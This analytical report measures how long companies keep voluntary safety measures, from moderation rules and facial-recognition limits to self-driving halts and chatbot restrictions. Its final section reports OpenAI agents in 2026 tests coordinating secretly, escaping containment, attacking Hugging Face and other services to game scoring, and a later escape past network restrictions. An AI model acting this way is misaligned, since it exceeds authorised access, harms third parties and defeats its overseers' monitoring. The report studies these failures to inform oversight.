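| Facebook's US fact-checking programme | False stories in the 2016 election | 15 Dec 2016 | 7 Apr 2025 | Biased fact-checkers and too much censorship | 100 |
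| IBM's exit from general-purpose facial recognition | Protests over the police killing of George Floyd | 8 Jun 2020 | Reaffirmed in 2023 | – | At least 38 |
| Microsoft's refusal to sell facial recognition to US police | The same protests | 11 Jun 2020 | In force in May 2024 | – | At least 46 |
| Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition | The same protests | 10 Jun 2020 | In force in May 2026 | – | At least 71 |

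Some of these dates depend on judgement. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in January 2025 that it would end US fact-checking, but the programme ran until 7 April, according to The Hill's *Meta fact-checking program to officially end Monday*. For Twitter, the table counts from May 2020, when the company introduced labels and warnings, but it had already broadened its COVID-19 guidance that March.

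The end date of Facebook's emergency changes is the least certain. The company made 63 changes, and the public does not know when most of them began or ended. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that users saw relatively less news from untrustworthy sources between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The table uses that period, although some changes probably ended sooner.

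Amazon's moratorium was still in the service terms of AWS, its cloud business, after a May 2026 update. For Microsoft and IBM, the table counts only up to a date when each company clearly confirmed its position. In May 2024, Microsoft added a ban on facial recognition by US police to the terms of one of its AI services. IBM repeated its promise in 2023 while defending a contract to supply the British government with a biometric matching system.

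### A median of two and a half years

With these three restrictions treated as censored, the Kaplan–Meier method gives the following curve. As before, n is the number of measures still under observation and d is the number that ended.

| Months | What happens | n | d | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Facebook's ad halt and feed changes end | 11 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 17 | Meta removes Trump's special penalties | 9 | 1 | 0.73 |
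| 25 | Meta's suspension of Trump ends | 8 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 30 | YouTube and Twitter drop their rules | 7 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 38–71 | Observation of IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stops | 5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 80 | Google drops its weapons pledge | 2 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 100 | Meta ends US fact-checking | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The median duration is 30 months, with or without Microsoft and IBM, whose current status is the hardest to confirm.

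Other choices about what to count change the median a great deal. Facebook always intended its two emergency measures to end, so they arguably do not belong with open-ended rules. Without them, the median is 80 months. If Trump's suspension and the penalties that followed count as a single measure, the median is 42 months.

Adding cases can have just as large an effect. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) lists many election measures that Facebook took after 2016. Two of them, a public library of political ads and identity checks for political advertisers, began in 2018 and were still running when Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, wrote in October 2021. Adding only these two would raise the share surviving at 30 months to 54% and the median to 80 months.

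The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 100 months for the median. Even this is too narrow, because the formula is meant for measures that are independent, and these are not. Five of the eleven come from Meta, and eight come from two episodes in 2020, the Floyd protests and the disputed election.

Every measure except the two emergency ones lasted at least 17 months. This finding is more reliable, and it counts against the idea that voluntary caution collapses within weeks of a scandal. However, a rule that a company dropped after six weeks would be less well known and so less likely to be in the table.

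### Elections and changes of government

The clearest political reversal is the end of Facebook's fact-checking, which Meta announced on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump began his second term. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reported that Meta's executives had moved quickly since the election to repair relations with conservatives. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the election a "cultural tipping point" in a video quoted in the University of Melbourne's *Meta is abandoning fact checking*. He also acknowledged that political events had partly prompted the changes, according to Arab News' *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025).

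OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) reports that when a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats, Trump answered "Probably". This is weak evidence, since Trump could not know Zuckerberg's motives and had reason to take the credit. Zuckerberg's own remarks are better evidence.

Google dropped its weapons pledge four weeks later, and just weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended the inauguration (Fortune, 2025). The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) reported that two senior Google executives wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complex geopolitical landscape. Google did not mention the election. Two rivals had already loosened their restrictions, OpenAI by removing its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024 and Meta by opening its Llama models to US defence agencies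 that November. Google may well have wanted to change the pledge anyway and waited until the political risk was low.

Elections also came up in two earlier reversals. YouTube ended its rule in June 2023 "with 2024 campaigns well underway", according to its *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*. The Hill reported that Meta removed Trump's special penalties days before the Republican convention because he was about to become the party's nominee. So in three of the six reversals that did not involve emergency measures, the company itself mentioned an election.

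Closeness to an election would prove little by itself, because the United States holds federal elections every two years and any date is within a year of one. The companies' statements are more informative, and so is when the two oldest rules ended. Facebook's fact-checking and Google's pledge began 18 months apart, but the companies announced their ends within a month of each other. If caution simply faded with age, there would be no reason for the two to end together.

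Yet both rules had survived most or all of Trump's first term, so a Trump presidency was not enough to end them. By 2025, keeping such rules had become riskier for the companies. In September that year, YouTube's owner, Alphabet, told Congress that YouTube would offer a way back to creators it had banned under its old COVID-19 and election rules. It was responding to subpoenas from a House committee, according to AP News' *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for COVID-19 and election misinformation* (2025). A week later, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over its suspension of his account in 2021, as Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2025) reports. Meta had settled a similar suit for $25 million that January.

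Politicians can also press companies to drop a rule, which complicates the enforcement view. In 2021 Facebook and YouTube were criticized for doing too little about false election claims, and four years later they paid to settle claims that they had done too much. A manager who saw both might reasonably conclude that the safest policy is to follow whoever holds power.

Content rules are unusually vulnerable to political swings because US conservatives widely regard them as censorship aimed at their side. Isolating a test network has no obvious opponents in either party. Google's pledge is a closer parallel for AI companies because it limited how the company could use its own technology. It lasted almost seven years without legal backing.

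### New owners, rivals and costs

Twitter's COVID-19 rule ended about four weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. Twitter had by then fired more than half its staff, including content moderators, according to DW's *Twitter rolls back policy barring COVID misinformation* (2022). Musk had criticised the company's approach to speech before he bought it, so he probably wanted the rule gone. The rule would also have been hard to enforce with so few people, so cost-cutting may have weakened it before Twitter formally ended it.

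CBS News' *Twitter stops enforcing its COVID misinformation policy* reported that Twitter added only one sentence to its website, which users noticed the following Monday.

Competitors' decisions can spread caution as well as end it. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their facial recognition businesses within four days of one another. The American Civil Liberties Union had been campaigning against Amazon's sales to police for two years, according to ACLU (2020), and Amazon gave way two days after IBM's decision. Meta also copied a rival in 2025, when it replaced fact-checking with a version of X's Community Notes, in which users add context to posts.

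Facebook may also have ended its emergency feed changes to protect its growth. Some Facebook employees claim this in a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, which Bagchi and colleagues cite. Rosen says instead that Facebook turned some measures off gradually as the warning signs subsided, and kept many until Joe Biden's inauguration. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute, and Rosen was answering accusations that Facebook had helped to cause the Capitol attack by lifting its measures too soon.

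Google's halt to political ads shows how hard it is to tell when a danger has passed. Google lifted the halt on 10 December 2020, reimposed it after the Capitol attack on 6 January and lifted it again in late February, according to Axios' *Facebook to lift political ad ban imposed after November election* (2021). Facebook kept its own halt throughout, except for ads aimed at voters in Georgia's runoff elections. Google's decision in December may have been reasonable given what it knew then, but it had to reverse that decision within about a month.

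### Whether the companies were right to drop the rules

The companies would argue that reversing a rule is not always a loss of caution. A rule written in a crisis may be badly designed, or the danger may pass. In either case, dropping the rule is good management, and a survival curve that counts the reversal as a failure is misleading.

Meta, for example, ended its suspension of Trump through a stated procedure and replaced it with a weaker safeguard. Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023) describes how such restrictions should end. Experts assess whether the risk to public safety has receded, looking at violence and other signs of unrest, and Meta extends the restriction if the risk is still serious. Trump returned after about two years under this kind of test, and he faced a further suspension of up to two years if he broke the rules again.

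Meta's case for removing the remaining penalties is weaker. It said it had never needed to use them, but they may have gone unused because they deterred him. Meta still had its general protocol for public figures in late 2024, although it had stopped applying the extra penalties to the man it wrote them for.

YouTube had removed tens of thousands of videos under its election rule and conceded that this "does curb some misinformation", but it argued that the rule could limit political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. This may be true, since people could still find the same claims on television and other websites. When a reporter asked how YouTube had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson only referred back to the company's statement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether YouTube learned something about its rule or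 wanted to avoid a fight during the campaign.

Meta's complaint that fact-checkers were biased is also hard to test. OPB cites research that found Republicans circulated more unfounded claims, so even a neutral fact-checker would have flagged more Republican posts. An imbalance in flags is therefore not evidence of bias, but it does not rule bias out, and researchers lack the data to settle the question for a whole platform. Meta also estimated that 10% to 20% of its post removals might be mistakes, but this has little bearing on the fact-checking programme because fact-checkers did not remove posts.

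Of these measures, only Facebook's emergency feed changes have independent evidence of their effect. Bagchi and colleagues found it while re-examining an experiment on Facebook users that ran from September to December 2020. Users of the normal feed, which an algorithm ranks, saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content than users who were given a chronological feed. But Facebook had made its emergency changes to the normal feed partway through the experiment, and the original published study did not report them.

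Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data on views of news articles and found that the share going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while the changes were in effect. They think the changes may explain a considerable part of the experiment's result. The data cannot show which of the 63 changes mattered, and news habits also shift after an election, which could account for some of the fall. False claims may also have surged in those weeks, in which case the changes had a larger effect than the 24% suggests.

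If the changes did cause the fall, Facebook gave up something useful when it ended them. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that such a feed might be worth keeping outside election periods. At least one such change lasted, according to Rosen. In late 2019 Facebook began phasing out feed models that promoted political posts based on how likely users were to share them, and he wrote that the change was still in place in 2021.

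After staff objected in 2018 to Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to help weapons systems identify targets, Google did not renew the contract and pledged not to develop weapons or surveillance that violated international norms. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the company for later replacing these promises with vague language. Google's executives argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI. Google may have changed its policy because the world had changed, or only because its own interests had. Even if the executives are right, the change can be seen as a loss of caution, because the risks of AI weapons that worried staff in 2018 had not gone away.

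### Why the limits on police use lasted

None of the three restrictions on facial recognition is known to have ended, although no regulator or law required them. One reason is probably that they cost the companies little. In June 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not been selling the technology to police and would not do so until there was a national law (Michigan Public, 2020). Microsoft therefore gave up possible future sales but no existing customers.

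The way Amazon framed its moratorium also helped it last. Amazon announced a one-year pause to give Congress time to pass rules, but Congress passed none. Just before the year was up, Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Dastin (2021). After that, the restriction stayed in place by default, as Microsoft's required security reviews did. Lifting it would also have revived old criticism, including over a 2018 test in which Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots.

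The restrictions are also narrow enough for the companies to keep much of the related business. IBM gave up only "general purpose" facial recognition, so it could say that its British contract was consistent with its promise. Amazon's terms ban police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, but allow searches for missing persons. Law enforcement agencies that use the software in investigations must meet conditions, such as having a trained person make decisions and publicly disclosing how they use it.

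When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had a project involving Rekognition, Amazon replied that the disclosure did not show a breach of the moratorium, Computer Weekly reported. In Britain, a former employee has alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon sold the technology to police there despite its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon denies it. If the former employee is right, Amazon stopped applying its rule in at least one country while the text remained in its terms, and the 71 months in the table overstate how long the restriction lasted.

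## How long companies halt or restrict a product after harm

The limits on facial recognition lasted partly because the companies gave up little by keeping them. A company that halts a product gives up far more, because it stops earning money from the product or stops learning how to improve it. Such halts are the closest parallels to a slowdown in AI development.

### Uber after the fatal crash of 2018

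On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms.

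Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. A few months earlier, it had cut the staff in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

Uber stopped testing self-driving cars on all public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing rights a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. In July its cars returned to Pittsburgh with people driving them, according to Roads & Bridges' *PennDOT approves Uber resuming AV testing*. Self-driving tests resumed there on 20 December, nine months after the crash.

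Uber chose when to apply to restart its autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania's transportation department approved the application. The company applied in November with a long safety report, The Trucker reported. The approval lasted one year and required a second backup driver at speeds above 25 mph, according to The Business Journal (2018). But the department's guidance was not legally binding because little state or federal law covered such tests, according to CBS News' *Uber To Resume Autonomous Vehicle Testing In Pittsburgh*.

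In May, a spokesman for Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, said the mayor wanted a full federal investigation before he would welcome Uber back, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Uber resumed testing about a year before the NTSB finished its report, but Peduto did get strict limits on the tests. *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018) reported that Uber promised two backup drivers in every car and no driving at night, on weekends or in bad weather.

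By then Uber had changed the parts of the system that failed in Tempe. The software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing mid-block and no longer delayed emergency braking. Volvo's own braking system stayed on as a backup. A camera monitored the driver, and a chime sounded if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also created a safety department that was independent of the engineers developing the cars.

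Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The test was fairly easy, since Uber ran it itself and its engineers had made the changes with that crash in mind.

In late 2019 Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices, at up to 25 mph instead of the earlier 45. Pennsylvania's approval covered all of Allegheny County and allowed higher speeds. So for about a year, Uber kept to tighter limits than the state required. This is hard to explain if only enforcement keeps companies careful, though Uber may have been concerned about the mayor or about renewing the approval.

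Uber's deepest and slowest reform was a full safety management system, a company-wide method of finding and controlling risks. In May 2019 Uber told investigators that the system would take four to five years. Nineteen months later it agreed to sell the whole unit to Aurora, a smaller self-driving company. In *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, Chapman and Hull (2020) reported that the unit was using up roughly $500 million a year and that investors had been pressing Uber for months to reconsider. They mention the death as one of several troubles, along with a lawsuit from a rival and the industry's discovery that the technology would take much longer than expected.

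### Cruise after the pedestrian injury of 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had gone further than Uber and was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, said a software defect could make a Cruise car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

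Cruise kept its driverless taxis running for three more weeks. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its permits for driverless cars, and Cruise then halted driverless operations across the country, Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA*. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department gave four grounds, including that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no set length, and Cruise would get its permits back only when the department was satisfied that the company had met its requirements.

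The misrepresentation probably did as much damage as the defect. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the federal regulator a video that showed the dragging but did not mention the dragging in two written reports. Cruise announced that a law firm it hired had interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Its agreement with them, described in the Department of Justice's *Cruise admits submitting false report*, required it to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.

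Cruise fixed the software quickly. By the time it recalled 950 vehicles on 7 November, it had updated all the cars in its supervised test fleet, according to NHTSA's recall notice. Its changes to leadership and staffing took longer. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported.

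Cruise (2024) planned to resume driving in stages. People would drive its cars around Phoenix from 9 April to make maps, then the cars would drive themselves with a safety driver on board, and driverless service would follow in a city not yet chosen. By 9 April, Cruise had hired a chief safety officer and formed a team to handle incident reports to regulators, but it was still reworking its crisis procedures and safety targets. The second stage began in Phoenix on 13 May (Cruise, 2024). Cruise chose the timing of both stages. It did not need California's permission to drive in Arizona, and California had never suspended its permit to test with a safety driver.

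In September 2024, Cruise announced that it would resume testing in California with at most five cars, all with drivers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *GM's Cruise to resume robotaxi testing in California this fall* (2024). Its driverless permits there were still suspended, a state spokesperson told NBC Bay Area.

That month Cruise also accepted a federal consent order with a $1.5 million penalty. For at least two years it had to meet NHTSA every quarter and report its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks, including any that would require it to scale back operations. Eleven weeks later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, compared with $2 million for the two penalties combined.

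Neither programme is known to have regained its earlier scale, so neither halt ended in a clear reversal. In a survival curve for halts, an analyst would probably count Cruise's as censored on the day GM gave up the programme, which assumes the closure was unrelated to how long the halt would otherwise have lasted. But a long halt uses up money without producing revenue, which makes closure more likely. Statisticians call such a closure a competing event, and treating it as ordinary censoring can give a misleading estimate of how soon halted products return.

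### Microsoft's limits on Bing conversations

Chatbot companies can restrict a product much more easily, often by changing a setting. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 with no limit on conversation length. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes confused its own answers with search results and users' questions, and gave unsuitable replies (gHacks, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*). Journalists and researchers got it to become "emotional" and reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). On 17 February, Microsoft limited the number of turns (a turn is one question and one reply).

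| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14–31 March, in stages | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Neowin's *Microsoft expands new Bing chat limits with major improvements coming Thursday* reported that Microsoft first raised Bing's chat limits within days and was already promising longer chats. The daily limit doubled within a week, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). The session limit doubled in 19 days and doubled again by day 42. After 15 weeks it was 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). If strictness is measured as one divided by the session limit, its half-life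 was initially 19 days. The decline then slowed, and some restriction remained in June.

Microsoft had a technical reason for some of the increases in the turn limit. The rise to eight turns came with a tagging system that helped the model distinguish users' words from search results and its own replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. When the limit reached ten, a Microsoft executive said steady engineering progress had given the company confidence, as quoted in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023).

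The limits on conversation length affected few people. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. The limits still did not last, because Microsoft saw longer conversations as part of the product and wanted from the start to bring them back.

### Google's suspension of images of people

Google imposed a longer pause in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024) admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Quartz reported that the pictures included racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era.

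The feature began to return about six months later, with a new image model. Google offered it first to paying users in English, according to *New in Gemini* (28 August). The company told reporters that it had improved its evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Google still blocked photorealistic images of identifiable people and all images of children.

No regulator had ordered the pause, and Google didn't need anyone's approval to end it. Google could probably take its time because it had suspended only one Gemini feature.

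### OpenAI's restrictions after suicides

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. On 14 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it worse for many users who had no such problems (quoted in Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*).

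Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems, had new tools and could relax the restrictions "in most cases", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). The announcement came about seven weeks after the lawsuit, while a US senator was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors. Altman's post gave no figures showing that the danger had fallen. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* linked the decision to reports that OpenAI was losing money, though a company can need money and also believe that its safeguards work.

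Altman had promised that one part of the plan, erotica for verified adults, would arrive in December, but in March 2026 OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" again, saying it had more important work to do first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also attributes the delay to objections from safety advisers and a 12% error rate in the age-detection tools. If that rate applied to minors, the tools would have let in 120,000 of every million who tried.

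Adult mode was mostly a new permission, so OpenAI could postpone it and still relax the mental health restrictions on how ChatGPT talked to people in distress. The delay therefore doesn't show that those restrictions stayed in place.

### xAI's limits on Grok's image editing

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. When journalists first asked about it, they received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. LexisNexis reported that California's attorney general opened an investigation and that several countries blocked Grok or began inquiries.

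xAI first introduced narrow limits and then, on 14 January, broader ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through that account. A further block on generating such images applied only in places where they were illegal, DW reported.

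That last rule fits the enforcement view unusually well, since the company was cautious exactly where the law required it. If a country repealed its law, the stated reason for the block there would no longer apply. It is also unclear when the editing ban took effect, because The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that it was not yet working when xAI announced it.

### Why some halts lasted longer

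| Case | Harm | Who could lift the measure | Time to first loosening | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving tests | A death | Uber, with Pennsylvania's approval | 9 months | Still on a one-mile loop after about 20 months |
| Cruise's driverless taxis | An injury | California for its own roads, Cruise elsewhere | Nearly 7 months, with safety drivers | Closed after 13 months, with driverless service still halted |
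| Bing's conversation limits | Disturbing replies | Microsoft | About 4 days | A looser limit after 15 weeks |
| Gemini's images of people | Offensive pictures | Google | 6 months | Back with some limits |
| ChatGPT's mental health restrictions | Suicides that families blame on the chatbot | OpenAI | Announced about 7 weeks after the lawsuit | Adult mode delayed in March 2026 |
| Grok's image limits | Sexualized images of real people | xAI, within local law | – | Reported gaps at the start |

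The severity of the harm explains part of this pattern. The two car crashes led to the longest waits, and Bing's strange remarks led to the shortest. ChatGPT is an exception, because OpenAI took much less time to announce looser restrictions after suicides than Google took to restore a feature that had produced offensive pictures. Severe harm may prolong a halt mainly when outsiders can prove that the product caused it. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within tenths of a second, whereas a suicide has many causes and OpenAI could dispute how much ChatGPT contributed.

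Who has the power to permit a restart also seems to affect how long a halt or restriction lasts. All four chatbot companies could loosen their own measures, and Microsoft did so within days. Microsoft also decided alone when to end its 2002 halt to Windows development. California could keep Cruise's driverless cars off its roads indefinitely, which was a much stronger threat than $2 million in penalties.

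A permit requirement sets a minimum length for a halt, but companies sometimes have their own reasons to wait longer. Cruise did not restart driverless service in Arizona or Texas, even though California's suspension did not apply there. It may have feared that another crash anywhere would end its chances in California, or it may not have trusted its own cars yet. Google waited six months, although no regulator was stopping it.

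A convincing technical fix helped end several of these measures. Microsoft loosened its limits as it improved the model, Uber restarted after its simulation, and Google brought images back with a new model. The exception was Cruise, which had a fix within about five weeks but never resumed its driverless service.

One reason is that nobody could prove on the road that the fix worked. Cruise estimated that, without it, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If such crashes happen at random, once every m miles on average, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−n/m). To show with 95% confidence that the fix has pushed the rate below one in m, the fleet must drive without such a crash until that chance falls to 5%:

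n = m · ln 20 ≈ 3m

Cruise would have needed to drive at least 30 million miles, and perhaps 300 million, to test whether its cars were safe. It had driven a little over 5 million driverless miles in total. Regulators therefore had to rely on simulations and on what Cruise told them, and they no longer trusted Cruise. Microsoft could test its chatbot much more easily, by letting thousands of people hold slightly longer conversations, reading the complaints the same day and lowering the limit on conversation length again if the replies got worse.

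Cost limited how long Uber and GM would keep their self-driving car programmes. Uber's unit spent $500 million a year, or about $42 million a month, whether or not its cars were on the road. Both companies could afford to keep waiting, but they stopped believing that the business was worth the cost.

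## OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026, each time after models under test got onto the internet without permission. This is the only full example so far of an incident, a halt and a restart at an AI developer. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart, so its position was closer to Microsoft's with Bing than to Cruise's.

### The July intrusion

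The problems began in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), while the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents that should have worked separately began using a shared internal service as a message board, and on 26 May one agent reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both that month, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board.

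On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. Security staff closed the gaps they knew of, rebuilt the service and let cybersecurity tests resume. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day it listed the service as rebuilt. OpenAI had therefore already stopped and restarted these tests before the two pauses it announced, relying on a fix that failed almost immediately.

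In the tests, agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that could not do so looked for help elsewhere. On 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's computers, and they later obtained a limited amount of private data. Fortune reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with another research group, Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

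Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's training had helped to cause the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment when their permitted tools did not work, and some earned rewards for answers they obtained this way. The tests also included tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

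Much of the attack did not even help the agents cheat. Many already had the hidden answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the test also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. METR likewise concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

OpenAI had safeguards that it did not use in these tests. When it later added the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the July incident in mind.

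### The first pause

Reuters described OpenAI's response as a pause in testing and Fortune described it as a pause in training, and both were partly right. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided job by job what else could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

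OpenAI had another reason for the slowdown besides the intrusion. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on dangerous capabilities. The training pause had started by then, so the intrusion probably triggered it. But OpenAI might have restricted work on Astra even without the Hugging Face intrusion.

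When OpenAI announced the slowdown on 18 August, the two-week pause had already ended, but much other work was still on hold. The largest planned training run had not started, and many Astra jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue. Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment research at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported.

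*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety, and OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned staff. OpenAI did not specify in either of its August statements what share of its total computing power it had moved to safety. The 20% figure for monitoring is relative to the computing power used by the work being monitored, so monitoring's share of the total could be much smaller. If that work used a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would take another 5% of the total.

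Some of the August reforms dealt with the failure to act on the warnings in May. OpenAI wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, staff had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

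### The second escape

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, another agent escaped containment. During an information-search task with no permitted internet access, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said the episode had exposed a gap in its network restrictions. Kahn concluded that the company's steps after July were insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports, in its headline, that a kill switch failed.

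OpenAI's second pause was in some ways broader. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, said that "all inference" for its most capable models had stopped, so the company was neither training nor running them. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming.

As far as anyone knows, the September escape did far less damage than the July intrusion, partly because OpenAI noticed it sooner. In July, more than a week passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. In September, monitors detected the model, and OpenAI says the pause began on the day of the escape.

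This complicates the earlier point that isolation is more likely to last than monitoring. An isolated network may stay in place for years with a mistake in its settings that nobody has found, and anyone recording which reforms survive would count the network as a success.

The extent of the September incident is uncertain. Transluce, an independent AI research organization, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about this when Kahn reported it.

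During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the test environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The gap that the September agent used was therefore one of several. OpenAI said it fixed the new flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. The exercise also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying error since February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but updated versions came out only after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

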